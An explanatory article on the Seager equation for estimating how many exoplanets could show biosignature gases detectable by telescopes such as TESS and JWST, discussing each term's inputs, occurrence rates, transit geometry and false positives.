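# The Seager equation: estimating how many planets could show detectable biosignature gases

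## The equation and its 2013 estimate

The Seager equation estimates how many planets outside the Solar System could show signs of life that a given set of telescopes could detect. Sara Seager, an astronomer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented it at a meeting in 2013. The equation multiplies a number of stars by five fractions, each of which removes stars or planets that would yield no detection. Astronomers can measure the three fractions that describe stars, planets and orbits, but they have to guess the two that describe life.

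### From Drake's equation to Seager's

Seager took the form from Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who in 1961 wanted to structure a discussion among colleagues about civilisations elsewhere in the Galaxy. National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, an account by Drake's daughter, describes him writing the formula on a blackboard as the meeting opened. The group then spent two days on its variables:

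N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we might receive. R* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life. Of those planets, fl is the fraction on which life appears. Of the planets with life, fi is the fraction on which intelligence emerges, and fc is the fraction of civilisations that develop technology detectable from space. L is the number of years those civilisations send signals. Multiplying the yearly rate at which they arise by L gives the number transmitting at any one time.

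The equation's result depends almost entirely on the values the user chooses. The astronomer Jill Tarter calls the equation "a great way to organize our ignorance". *Drake's Birthday, Seager, Roddenberry & the Odds for Extraterrestrial Life* (2020), a post by the Vancouver branch of the Royal Astronomical Society of Canada, uses optimistic values and gets 189 civilisations. Other people's values have produced anything from one to millions.

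Seager asked the narrower question of whether astronomers could detect life of any kind, by any means, in the very near future. Two NASA missions, both due in 2013 to launch around 2018, made the question practical. The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS) would look for rocky planets around small nearby stars, and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) would then examine the atmospheres of the best of them. In *The Drake Equation revisited* (2013), an interview with *Astrobiology Magazine*, Seager explained that the method could not distinguish bacteria from an intelligent species, since either might produce the gas a telescope detected. She did not regard her formula as a correction of Drake's. In io9's *A New Equation Reveals Our Exact Odds of Finding Alien Life*, she suggested the name "parallel Drake Equation", but the website's writer preferred "the Seager Equation".

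### How a telescope could find a gas made by life

A biosignature gas is one that living things make and that can build up in a planet's atmosphere enough for a distant telescope to detect. Carbon dioxide is not a useful sign of life, even though humans exhale it, because lifeless planets have it too. Oxygen is the standard example of a biosignature gas. It makes up about a fifth of Earth's air, and Seager told io9 that there would be about ten billion times less of it without plants and photosynthetic bacteria.

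The 2013 plan relied on transits, in which a planet crosses the face of its star as seen from Earth and the star dims slightly. TESS finds planets by that dimming. During a transit, a little starlight also passes through the thin ring of atmosphere around the planet's edge, and each gas in the ring absorbs its own set of wavelengths. Seager compares this to shining a flashlight through fog in Big Think's *The biggest obstacle to discovering life beyond Earth*. Transmission spectroscopy identifies the gases from the missing wavelengths.

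The effect is tiny, and its size explains the choice of stars. Seager, Welbanks and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for detecting signs of life on exoplanets in the JWST era*, estimate it by comparing the area of the atmospheric ring with the area of the star's disc:

signal ≈ 6 × H × Rp / Rs²

Rp is the planet's radius and Rs is the star's. H is the atmosphere's scale height, the height over which pressure falls by a factor of about 2.7, and the formula assumes a ring of atmosphere three scale heights thick. For Earth and the Sun (H = 8 km, Rp = 6,400 km, Rs = 700,000 km), the signal is about 0.6 parts per million, which the paper rounds to one. The paper also assumes that JWST cannot reliably measure anything below 30 parts per million, so the telescope could not reliably measure the signal from a twin of Earth orbiting a twin of the Sun.

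M dwarfs, or red dwarfs, are small, cool, dim stars and the most common kind in the Sun's neighbourhood. They are between a tenth and half as wide as the Sun. The signal is inversely proportional to the square of the star's radius, so it is 4 to 100 times larger than for the same planet around a Sun-sized star. On these figures, an Earth twin exceeds the 30-part floor only if its star is less than about a seventh as wide as the Sun, so the smallest M dwarfs are by far the best targets.

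Their dimness also helps, because a dim star's habitable zone is close to the star. This zone is the range of distances at which a rocky planet could have liquid water on its surface. Planets there complete their orbits quickly, which gives observers more frequent chances to look for an atmosphere (Astronomy, 2025).

Astronomers of Drake's generation would probably have rejected planets in the habitable zones of M dwarfs. Such a planet eventually keeps the same face towards its star, as the Moon does towards Earth, and people assumed that a world with one hot side and one cold side could not support life. Seager said in the 2013 interview that computer models have since shown that an atmosphere can carry heat from one side to the other.

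### The six terms

The equation reads:

N = N* × FQ × FHZ × FO × FL × FS

Here N stands for how many planets have biosignature gases that the search could detect. The terms that produce it are, in order:

- N*, the number of stars in the search.
- FQ, the fraction of those stars that are quiet, with little flaring and little variation in brightness. Variation hides the dimming that a transit causes. Strong ultraviolet light from an active star also sets off chemical reactions that destroy many biosignature gases, and the activity may harm life directly.
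- FHZ, the fraction of quiet stars with rocky planets in the habitable zone. Strictly this should be an average number of planets per star, since a star with two such planets offers two chances.
- FO, the fraction of those planets that the telescopes can observe. For TESS and JWST the planet must transit, which depends on how its orbit happens to lie relative to our line of sight.
- FL, the fraction of the observable planets that have life.
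- FS, the fraction of the living planets on which life produces a gas we can detect.

Each fraction applies only to the stars or planets that remain after the earlier fractions. *Calculating the Number of Observable Life-Supporting Planets* (2013), a post on a mathematics blog, defines FL as the share of rocky, observable planets in the habitable zone that have life, and FS as a share of those planets with life. Some of these conditions matter more than others. The tilt of an orbit as seen from Earth does not affect whether the planet has life, so FL would be the same for transiting and non-transiting planets. A star's flaring may well affect whether its planets have life, so a value of FL for rocky planets in general could be wrong for the planets of quiet M dwarfs. An FHZ averaged over all M dwarfs could also be wrong for quiet ones if quiet and active stars have different planets.

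Seager designed FS, the last term, to cover whether life makes a suitable gas, whether conditions on some planets rule out the detection of certain gases, and whether observers might miss a gas for technical reasons. Clouds are one such reason, and *The future of spectroscopic life detection on exoplanets* (Seager, 2014) lists them among the lessons of the first decade of atmospheric studies. FS combines biology, atmospheric chemistry and engineering, so a better telescope alone would raise its value.

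N is an expected number, so it can be a fraction, and a search with N = 2 may find more or fewer than two planets. If every input were right and each planet's result were independent of the others, such a search would still find none about one time in seven.

N counts planets within one search, made with particular instruments. Some summaries instead present the equation as an estimate of how many habitable planets the Galaxy contains, and RASC Vancouver labels the result "2 civilizations". Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, use a similar chain of factors and distinguish the two quantities. They assume about ten billion potentially habitable planets in the Galaxy. The number that astronomers could scan for biosignatures is about 4 following the TESS survey, and about 11 for future ground-based telescopes that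 image planets directly. For the same frequency of life, N would therefore be nearly three times as large in the second case.

Only FHZ and FL depend on nature alone. A larger mirror raises N*, a different technique changes FO, and better instruments can raise FS and make noisier stars usable. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar exploration, called this the equation's weak point, because its answer changes with technology while Drake's does not. The reader is right about the difference, but it is a weakness only if N is meant to measure how common life is. People deciding whether a search is worth the telescope time need an N that depends on the telescope.

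### The inputs and the answer of two

Seager gave some of her inputs in the *Astrobiology Magazine* interview. She used 30,000 for N*, the number of stars bright enough for JWST to collect sufficient light through a planet's atmosphere. TESS was to survey about 500,000 stars, so JWST, the follow-up telescope, set the limit. *Relative Likelihood of Success* (2018), a paper with a nearly identical equation, also gets roughly 30,000 by counting the stars within about 100 light years.

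When the interviewer asked about rocky planets in the habitable zone, Seager gave 0.15, a figure from the Kepler space telescope's survey of small stars, and added that it was "for quiet stars". She set FL to 1, meaning that every observable rocky planet in a habitable zone has life. She said she wanted to be optimistic, that the choice matters a great deal, and that readers could insert their own number. She called both FL and FS guesses.

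The product was about two inhabited planets within a decade. In the same interview, Seager called the chance of finding life in that time "a remote shot". The two statements are consistent because the estimate sets FL, the fraction of planets with life, to its maximum of 1. The equation is linear, so the estimate falls to 0.2 if one planet in ten has life and to 0.02 if one in a hundred does. Seager made a more careful claim in *Worlds Without End*, an interview for *Discover* (Hadhazy 2014). She said that if a rocky planet with signs of life in its atmosphere transits a bright, nearby M dwarf, astronomers will be able to find it. This claim is about what telescopes can detect and leaves open whether any such planet exists.

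Seager did not give separate values for FQ, FO or FS in her interviews with *Astrobiology Magazine*, io9 and *Discover*, but their product can be calculated from her other figures. Multiplying 30,000 by 0.15 and by 1 leaves 4,500 planets. For the final estimate to be two, FQ × FO × FS must be about 0.00044, or one in 2,250. The RASC Vancouver post gives a full set of values second-hand, attributing it to her.

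| Term | *Astrobiology Magazine* interview, 2013 | RASC Vancouver, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| N* | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| FQ | no separate figure | 0.15 for FQ × FHZ |
| FHZ | 0.15, "for quiet stars" | included above |
| FO | "simple geometry", no figure | 0.001 |
| FL | 1 | 1 |
| FS | a guess, no figure | 0.5 |
| N | 2 | 2.25, rounded to 2 |

The second-hand values reproduce her answer, but they assume one meaning of 0.15 where the interview is ambiguous. In the post, 0.15 is FQ × FHZ, so 15 in every 100 M dwarfs are both quiet and have a suitable planet. FO × FS must then equal 0.00044, and the post's values for those two multiply to 0.0005, which is close enough. The interview can also mean that 15 in every 100 *quiet* stars have such a planet, which is how Centauri Dreams read it. FQ would then still have to be applied, and with the post's other values, N stays at two only if about nine in ten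 M dwarfs count as quiet.

*Calculating the Number of Observable Life-Supporting Planets* mistakenly reads 0.15 as the fraction of stars that are quiet, although Seager was answering a question about planets. Anyone who follows this reading will also multiply by a measured FHZ, which counts the scarcity of habitable-zone planets twice.

The value of 0.001 for FO also needs explaining, because a planet in the habitable zone of a small M dwarf has a one to two per cent chance of transiting, which is at least ten times higher. The post defines FO as the fraction of systems that transit *and* that JWST can observe, so the figure presumably includes a further cut for targets that are too faint or otherwise unsuitable. The astronomical terms leave 4.5 planets to examine, close to the figure of about 4 that Balbi and Grimaldi give for TESS, but would leave at least 45 without this cut.

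Small differences of this kind have produced different "original" answers. *Equations II* (2018), a speculative-biology blog post, reports that an online calculator returned 0.45 planets with settings labelled as Seager's original values and 750 with those labelled as today's optimistic estimate. The lower figure is exactly a fifth of 2.25, so the calculator may have applied a separate quiet-star fraction of 0.2 while leaving the 0.15 unchanged. Seager sent readers to the same calculator in 2020.

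### The 2018 review

Seager returned to the equation in *The search for habitable planets with biosignature gases* (2018), a review article in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, where she called it a "Biosignature Drake Equation". She now asked about the chances of identifying biosignature gases in the next two decades, twice the earlier period. The missions also slipped, with TESS launching in April 2018 and JWST at the end of 2021.

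*The DRAKE mission* (2022), which takes the equation from the review, lists the same six terms with some changes. FHZ is an occurrence rate, the average number of planets per star. FQ becomes the fraction of stars suitable for planet-finding, which excludes variable stars and binaries (pairs of stars orbiting each other), and its definition no longer includes the destruction of gases by ultraviolet light. N* is the number of stars considered, of any type, and *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020) likewise defines it as the number of stars in the survey. In that form the equation applies to any search, including the direct imaging for which Balbi and Grimaldi quote 11 planets.

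Seager's public statements became more cautious over the same years. In *How will humanity first discover ET Life?* (2020), she expected "only a handful of ideally suitable planets" and warned that nobody could guarantee that life had produced a suspect gas. She later told Big Think that her generation would find "biosignature objects of interest", not confirmed life. Seager and colleagues reviewed the planets on JWST's observing lists for its first three annual cycles and found only a few Earth-sized ones that were cool enough and within the telescope's reach. That is about as many as the 4.5 that the second-hand 2013 inputs imply.

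## Measuring the stars, planets and transits

Astronomers know some of the equation's four astronomical terms much more precisely than others. Geometry gives the chance of a transit to within a few per cent, but estimates of the number of habitable-zone planets range from 9 to 33 per 100 M dwarfs. The share of stars that count as quiet can be one in five or four in five, depending on the definition.

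### The number of stars

N* is a count of stars, so the main difficulty is deciding which ones to include. Seager selected stars by brightness and used a count of 30,000, while Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*, limited the count to stars within 30 parsecs (about 100 light years).

The 30-parsec limit is too short to include 30,000 stars. The European satellite Gaia measured distances from the shift in each star's apparent position as Earth goes round the Sun, and its catalogue holds about 330,000 objects within 100 parsecs. Scaling by volume gives about 9,000 within 30 parsecs, and a sphere containing 30,000 would have to reach out to about 45 parsecs. *On the bio-habitability of M-dwarf planets* (Wandel, 2018) uses a formula that implies only about 4,300 suitable red dwarfs within 30 parsecs.

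Seager's figure could still be right as a count of sufficiently bright stars, but many of those stars would be too large for JWST to detect the atmosphere of an Earth-sized planet. The count is lower if it includes only small stars. *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (Gillis, Cloutier and Pass, 2026) reports the deepest search so far for planets around M dwarfs with less than 0.4 times the Sun's mass. The search began with 11,103 such stars within 100 parsecs, all bright enough for TESS to detect a transiting planet somewhat larger than Earth. Removing probable binaries and stars with unsuitable colours or masses left 8,134.

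### Quiet stars

Seager had two reasons for wanting quiet stars, and they lead to different values of FQ.

Changes in a star's brightness can hide a transit. The fraction of light a planet blocks is the square of the ratio of its radius to the star's, so Earth crossing the Sun blocks about 80 parts per million. Sun-like stars vary by 10 to 30 parts per million over times similar to the length of a transit, which made such planets hard for the Kepler space telescope to find. Earth crossing an M dwarf a fifth as wide as the Sun would block about 2,100 parts per million, but M dwarfs vary more because they flare and dark spots move across their discs as they rotate.

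Software can remove much of this variation. Gillis and colleagues cut the flares out of their data, then modelled and subtracted the rotation signal for the 1,586 stars, about one in five, where it was strong. If rotation made no difference to the search, about 15 of their 77 planet candidates should have orbited those stars, but only 10 did. The shortfall is small enough that chance could explain part of it, and it suggests that variability causes a survey to miss some planets, but far from all of them. For finding transits alone, an FQ of 0.8 would be reasonable.

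The second reason is that ultraviolet light from the star destroys biosignature gases, and data processing can't correct for that loss. The loss depends on the star's ultraviolet output and how often it flares, and the red light that TESS records is only an indirect guide to either. Lingam and Loeb put the share of non-flaring stars at about 0.2, without an error range.

Stars vary continuously in activity, so any value of FQ depends on a chosen cut-off. Gillis and colleagues counted a star with a rotation period longer than a day as variable only if its rotation signal exceeded the typical scatter in its data. An earlier TESS survey by Kristo Ment and David Charbonneau detected rotation in a larger share of stars, and the stricter test used by Gillis and colleagues explains at least part of the difference. The equation's single FQ has to cover both of Seager's reasons for wanting quiet stars.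 A useful planet must meet both criteria, so the more demanding one sets the value, and 0.2 is the safer choice.

JWST observations have since added a third reason. Starspots change the colour of a star's light in ways that can imitate gases in a planet's atmosphere, and Seager and colleagues report that this contamination dominates the measured signal for TRAPPIST-1. TRAPPIST-1 is a very small star 12 parsecs away with seven Earth-sized planets, some of which are among JWST's best targets. A strict cut-off for activity could therefore exclude the system observers most want to study.

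### Rocky planets in the habitable zone

Turning a count of planets into an occurrence rate means correcting for those the survey missed. A planet can escape detection because its orbit never carries it across the star, or because the software fails to pick out the dip. Astronomers calculate the first loss from geometry. They measure the second by adding artificial transits to real data and recording how many the software recovers. The most likely rate is then:

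planets per star = planets found / (stars searched × chance of a transit × share of transits recovered)

Suppose a survey of 8,000 stars finds five planets of a given type, each with a 2 per cent chance of transiting and a 20 per cent chance of being detected if it does. The estimated rate is 5 / (8,000 × 0.02 × 0.2), or about 0.16 planets per star. Each detection represents 250 planets, so one more, even a false alarm, would raise the estimate to 0.19. Gillis and colleagues rejected 455 of their 532 initial transit-like signals, 23 of them by hand.

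Estimates already disagreed in 2013. Seager used 0.15, but *The Drake Equation revisited* also quotes 6 per cent for Earth-sized planets in the habitable zones of red dwarfs. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the later work. Courtney Dressing and David Charbonneau published the best-known Kepler estimate in 2015. Danley Hsu and colleagues in 2020, and Galen Bergsten and colleagues in 2023, made new estimates using Gaia's improved measurements of the stars.

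| Estimate | Telescope | Habitable zone | Planets per 100 M dwarfs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing and Charbonneau | Kepler | conservative | 16 (9 to 33) |
| Dressing and Charbonneau | Kepler | optimistic | 24 (16 to 42) |
| Hsu and colleagues | Kepler | conservative | 33 (21 to 43) |
| Bergsten and colleagues | Kepler | conservative | 9 (1 to 27) |
| Gillis and colleagues | TESS | optimistic | 14 (5 to 24) |
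| Gillis and colleagues | TESS | conservative | fewer than 35 |

Seager's 0.15 is still a fair central value, and more than a decade of further work has hardly narrowed the range around it.

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of the habitable zone. Gillis and colleagues' conservative zone covers planets that receive between 0.2 and 0.9 times Earth's starlight. At the inner edge a planet starts to lose its water, and at the outer edge even a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere no longer keeps the surface warm enough. Their optimistic zone extends inwards to twice Earth's starlight, on the inference that Venus once had liquid water. They found no planets in the conservative zone, so they could set only an upper limit there.

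Size limits matter as much. Dressing and Charbonneau counted planets of 1 to 1.5 Earth radii, while Hsu's team started at 0.75. Fernandes and colleagues cite an analysis of Sun-like stars in which lowering the minimum from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled the rate. Surveys miss most planets that small, so astronomers apply a very large correction to each one they find. Wandel and Gale (2019), in *The Bio-habitable Zone and atmospheric properties for Planets of Red Dwarfs*, quote rates from 10 to 75 per cent, depending on how the zone is defined.

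The zone may also be wider than either definition allows. On a planet that always keeps the same face to its star, water could stay liquid on part of the surface even if the planet's average temperature is unsuitable. *Exoplanets beyond the Conservative Habitable Zone* (2025) argues that this greatly increases the number of M-dwarf planets worth examining.

The rest of the spread comes from the data. A transit gives a planet's size only relative to its star, so an error in the star's radius causes an error in the planet's. Gaia's measurements led to many stars in the 2015 sample being reclassified as something other than M dwarfs, and some of their planets turned out to be too large or too hot to count. There are also very few detections. For Sun-like stars, Fernandes and colleagues report that adding or removing one rocky candidate in the zone can change the rate by a factor of two or three.

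*The CARMENES search for exoplanets around M dwarfs* (2025) looks for the slight wobble that a planet causes in its star, a method that does not require a transit. It concentrates on stars of at most 0.16 solar masses, whose habitable zones are close in, where planets cause a wobble that is easier to detect.

Even an exact FHZ would not be the fraction of stars with habitable planets. The zone's edges come from climate models that assume a suitable atmosphere, and a planet in the zone may have no atmosphere or no water. Venus is not habitable, but it would count as a rocky planet in the optimistic zone of Gillis and colleagues because it is nearly Earth's size and receives about 1.9 times Earth's sunlight.

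M dwarfs emit strong X-rays and ultraviolet light for longer than Sun-like stars do, and this radiation can strip a planet of its atmosphere. Wandel and Gale are more hopeful, arguing that the radiation may matter less to life in water, that a magnetic field could protect the atmosphere, and that a planet could gain a second atmosphere once its star becomes less active. In Seager's equation, uninhabitable planets in the habitable zone reduce FL, the fraction with life.

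### The chance of a transit

In 2013 Seager called FO "just simple geometry", and for the transit itself that is correct. Let a be the planet's distance from its star and i the tilt of its orbit, with 90 degrees meaning that we see the orbit edge-on. Seen from Earth, the planet passes the centre of the star at an apparent distance of a × cos i. It crosses the disc if that distance is smaller than the star's radius:

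a × cos i < Rs

Orbits point in random directions, and for random directions cos i is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability that it is smaller than Rs / a is therefore Rs / a itself:

chance of a transit = Rs / a

The Sun's radius is 0.00465 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), so a distant observer would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing Earth transit. For a star with a fifth of the Sun's radius and a planet orbiting at 0.05 units, the chance is 0.2 × 0.00465 / 0.05, or about 1.9 per cent. The main uncertainty is the star's radius. M dwarfs are about 5 per cent larger than stellar models predict, which would raise the chance from 1.9 to 2.0 per cent.

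Far fewer planets are usable, because a telescope also has to detect their transits. TESS observes each strip of sky for about 28 days at a time. Gillis and colleagues had no consecutive observation periods for 57 per cent of their stars, and from a single period their method can find only planets with orbits of up to 14 days. It therefore missed LHS 1140 b, a known planet with a 24.7-day orbit. For planets of 1 to 1.5 Earth radii, their software recovered 65 per cent of the artificial transits when the orbit was shorter than a day, 17 per cent at 7 to 15 days, and 6.5 per cent at 15 to 30 days.

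The planet in the example above would take about nine days to orbit a star with a fifth of the Sun's mass. Multiplying 1.9 per cent by 17 per cent gives 0.003, so TESS would find about one such planet in 300. JWST could then study the planet's atmosphere only if the star were small, bright and close enough. Lingam and Loeb's FO of 0.001 is plausible after these losses. An FO of 0.01 would require more than half of the transiting planets in the example to be both found and suitable. FO should rise as TESS returns to the same stars.

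### The product and the planets found

With 0.2 for quiet stars, the terms before life multiply to:

30,000 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.9

The 2013 inputs, which were reported second-hand, gave 4.5 planets because they had no separate cut for quiet stars. Raising FO to 0.01 gives 9 planets. The error range on the TESS occurrence rate matters less, since it only moves the baseline estimate of 0.9 planets to between 0.3 and 1.4. Setting FQ to 0.8 gives 3.6 planets, and replacing the 30,000 stars with Gaia's 9,000 stars within 30 parsecs gives about 0.3.

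Wandel's estimate was much higher, at 20 to 40 planets for TESS to detect. (The summary of his paper gives a wider range of 10 to 40.) He assumed 0.5 habitable-zone planets per red dwarf, which gives about 2,000 planets around the 4,300 red dwarfs within 30 parsecs, and a 1 to 2 per cent chance that each planet transits. Most of the disagreement comes from the inputs. With an occurrence rate of 0.15, the same stars would have 6 to 13 transiting planets. If TESS recovered 17 per cent of those, it would find one or two, though it should recover a larger share around the nearest and brightest stars.

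The discoveries so far are closer to the lower estimates. None of the 77 candidates in the survey by Gillis and colleagues is in the conservative habitable zone. One of them, Gliese 12 b, is a rare temperate, Earth-sized planet with a 12.8-day orbit. In December 2025, NASA's archive listed only six confirmed transiting planets from all surveys with 20- to 30-day orbits around M dwarfs of this kind.

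Seager and colleagues found only a few Earth-sized targets for JWST, namely LP 791-18 d and some of the TRAPPIST-1 planets. They also list up to six larger planets, called sub-Neptunes. These have puffier atmospheres, which are easier to observe, but they are probably too hot for life.

The number of Earth-sized targets, a few, is within the range of 0.9 to 9, but this only weakly supports the inputs. Most of the targets orbit one star, TRAPPIST-1, and astronomers discovered its planets before TESS launched. Planets that orbit in nearly the same plane tend to transit together, so a search can easily find several or none when the expected number is one.

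### When a telescope images planets directly

The Habitable Worlds Observatory, which NASA plans to build, would block a star's light and photograph the planets around it. The planets would not need to transit, so FO would no longer include Rs / a. It would instead be the fraction of habitable-zone planets that are bright enough, and appear far enough from their star, for the telescope to distinguish them from the star's glare.

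This favours nearby Sun-like stars over M dwarfs. At 10 parsecs, a planet one astronomical unit from its star appears at most 0.1 arcseconds from it (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The M-dwarf planet, at 0.05 astronomical units, would appear 20 times closer to its star. Searching nearby Sun-like stars makes N* much smaller and FO much larger. It also changes FHZ. Fernandes and colleagues cite the final Kepler result for such stars, 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star in the conservative habitable zone.

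The 2020 decadal survey, which set American astronomers' priorities for future projects, recommended the telescope and gave it a target of about 25 potentially habitable planets. To reach that target at the Kepler rates, the number of suitable stars multiplied by FO would have to be between about 42 and 68. Those rates are extrapolated from larger planets and shorter orbits, because Kepler reliably detected very few Earth-sized planets in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars. If the true rate were a third of what the designers assumed, a telescope built to examine 25 planets would have about eight to examine.

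## Evidence on life and detectable gases

The astronomical terms leave about one to nine planets for JWST to examine. Nobody has measured FL, the fraction of these planets with life. Some evidence on FS, the fraction of inhabited planets with a detectable gas, suggests that its value for JWST is well below the 0.5 in the second-hand 2013 inputs.

### Why FL has no measured value

Earth is the only planet we know to have life, but its example gives no reason to prefer a high value of FL to a low one. Observers always find their home planet inhabited, whether life arises on every suitable planet or on one in a trillion. An observation favours one value of FL over another only if it is more probable under that value, and the probability that observers find life on their home planet is 1 for every FL large enough to produce any observers.

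Life's early start on Earth may be only weak evidence that life starts easily. Kohji Tsumura, in *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history*, cites evidence of life 3.7 to 4.1 billion years ago, when Earth was less than a billion years old. Observers took roughly 4 billion years to evolve here, and Tsumura quotes a climate model in which most life on Earth will die out within another 1.3 billion years or so. If evolution is as slow elsewhere, a planet where life begins much later becomes uninhabitable before observers appear. Observers would then usually find that life began early on their planet, even if early starts were rare.

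Guesses therefore vary enormously for the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then technology. The published values listed by Tsumura range from about 1 to less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The lowest, from a 2020 paper on the emergence of life, rests on the assumption that intelligence nearly always follows. Life that began independently on Mars, Europa or Enceladus would be much better evidence of how often life begins than life on Earth, because our existence does not depend on it.

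### The three parts of FS

FS is the product of three shares:

FS = share of living planets that make the gas × share of those where it builds up × share of those where the telescope can identify it

For FS to be 0.5, each share would have to be about 0.8.

### Oxygen and methane in Earth's past

A planet can have abundant life for a very long time without much oxygen in its air. Seager and colleagues date oxygen-producing photosynthesis to about 3.5 billion years ago. Oxygen did not rise permanently to measurable levels until about 2.4 billion years ago, and it took much longer to reach today's 20 per cent. A distant astronomer looking for oxygen would have missed life on Earth for nearly half of the planet's history.

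Tsumura used this delay to calculate FS. He started from the fossil record of marine animals over the past 540 million years, which shows what share of genera (groups of related species) disappeared in each interval of about 3 million years. He fitted a smooth curve to those shares and extended it to find how often an event would be severe enough to kill everything. The answer was a 0.15 per cent chance in each interval, so the chance that life survives for T million years is:

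0.9985^(T/3)

Oxygen rose 1.3 to 1.7 billion years after life began. The formula gives a 52 per cent chance of surviving for 1.3 billion years and a 42 per cent chance of surviving for 1.7 billion. Tsumura took these as values of FS and concluded that the original guess of 0.5 was reasonable.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation applies the extinction rate of recent marine animals to microbes that lived billions of years earlier, leaves out the heavy asteroid bombardment of the young Earth, and assumes that life on every planet produces oxygen on Earth's schedule. Tsumura's 99 per cent range for survival over one interval is 0.9927 to 0.9997, which would put FS between 0.04 and 0.88 for the 1.3-billion-year delay, but he quotes a far narrower range of 0.46 to 0.53.

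The calculation also estimates something slightly different from FS, which applies to planets that have life now. FL already excludes planets where life died out before making oxygen. A more direct estimate is the share of life's history on Earth that came after the rise of oxygen, which is 2.4 billion years out of 3.7 to 4.1 billion, or about 0.6. This estimate still relies on a single planet's history and covers only whether oxygen is present. JWST is unlikely to detect oxygen on a rocky planet, because the gas absorbs at too short a wavelength and the telescope is not sensitive enough to ozone, which forms from oxygen.

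Methane is a better prospect. Microbes probably kept the early Earth's methane at 100 to 10,000 times its present level (Thompson, Krissansen-Totton and colleagues, 2022, *The case and context for atmospheric methane as an exoplanet biosignature*). The paper cites estimates that JWST could detect that much methane on TRAPPIST-1 e, a rocky planet in its star's habitable zone, by observing 5 to 10 transits if the star caused no interference. JWST would therefore have a better chance of detecting life on a planet like the early Earth than on one like today's Earth.

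### Could enough life sustain the gas?

Life on Earth makes thousands of gases, but most never build up. A gas typically has to reach 1 to 100 parts per million before a telescope could detect it, while many biological gases in Earth's air are present only in parts per billion or trillion. Ultraviolet light from a planet's star breaks many of them down. A quiet M dwarf emits less ultraviolet light, so the same output from life produces a higher concentration.

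Seager, Bains and Hu (2013), in *A Biomass-Based Model to Estimate the Plausibility of Exoplanet Biosignature Gases*, devised a test for whether life could plausibly keep up with these losses. They first calculate how much of the gas a telescope would need to see, and then how fast life must release it to maintain that amount. For gases that organisms make for purposes other than obtaining energy, the last step is a division:

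biomass per square metre = gas released per square metre per second / gas made per gram of organism per second

Laboratory cultures provide the rate at which each gram of organisms produces gas. For gases that are by-products of obtaining energy, such as methane, the model instead uses the minimum energy each gram needs to stay alive to estimate how many organisms the reaction must support.

Researchers can then compare the estimated biomass with life on Earth. The paper treats 10 grams per square metre as sensible, 100 as plausible and 5,000 as possible. Ocean plankton reach 5 to 10 grams per square metre, active soil microbes 100 to 200, and intensively farmed crops 5,000 or more. The model is accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100, so it can rule out an absurd biomass but cannot distinguish a plausible one from a slightly implausible one.

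On an Earth-like planet orbiting a Sun-like star, a detectable amount of chloromethane would require an implausible amount of life. Dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that marine plankton make, is a more plausible candidate. Seager and colleagues cite a simulation of the planet K2-18 b in which sulfur gases became detectable when life released them at about 20 times the rate at which Earth's life releases DMS. If plankton made DMS at their laboratory rate, releasing that much would take only about 0.001 grams of plankton per square metre, and even a hundred times that biomass would be modest.

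### Gases that need no life

A gas can be abundant and easy to identify but still come from a lifeless process. Seager, Bains and Hu argued that methane and other by-products of energy-yielding reactions will always have such false positives, because the same ingredients are available to geological processes. Gases that organisms make for more specialised reasons, such as DMS, are less likely to have a lifeless source, but organisms tend to make them in smaller amounts.

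Oxygen can build up without life if a planet overheats and its oceans evaporate. Ultraviolet radiation splits the water vapour, the light hydrogen escapes to space, and the oxygen stays behind. Planets close to their stars are especially prone to this, which is a concern for planets around M dwarfs.

On Earth, life and its remains release about 30 trillion moles of methane a year, while volcanoes on land release less than 0.001 trillion and undersea volcanoes about 0.01 trillion. Other gases in a planet's atmosphere can help show whether its methane comes from life. Lifeless processes that make a lot of methane often make carbon monoxide too, whereas many microbes consume carbon monoxide. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider methane persuasive evidence of life when it occurs with carbon dioxide and little carbon monoxide. In the models they review, the ratio of carbon monoxide to methane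 is about 100 times higher on lifeless planets than on inhabited ones.

That difference may be too small for JWST to measure. Seager and colleagues report that current estimates of gas abundances from weak signals can differ by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. They also list 18 gases and groups of gases proposed as signs of life or technology. None meets all their requirements for a distinctive spectrum, a plausible production rate and no significant false positives.

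### TRAPPIST-1 e and starspots

TRAPPIST-1 e is probably JWST's best chance to study the air of a temperate rocky planet. Its star is only slightly wider than Jupiter, so an atmosphere with Earth's scale height would produce a signal of about 40 parts per million, barely above the floor of 30 that Seager and colleagues assume. JWST achieved a precision of about 50 parts per million in a single transit of a brighter star, so observers must combine many transits.

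Starspot contamination comes from the way astronomers work out a planet's apparent size, which is to compare the light it blocks with the light of the whole star. If cool spots lie outside the planet's path, the planet blocks a brighter-than-average part of the disc and looks too large. The error varies with wavelength, and because cool spots contain water vapour, it can even imitate water in the planet's air. In the simplest model:

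measured dip = true dip / (1 − f × (1 − r))

Here f is the fraction of the star's disc that spots cover, and r is the brightness of a spot relative to the rest of the star at a given wavelength. TRAPPIST-1 e blocks about 5,000 parts per million of its star's light. If spots cover a tenth of the disc and r is 0.5 at one wavelength and 0.6 at another, the measured dips differ by about 55 parts per million, even if the planet has no atmosphere.

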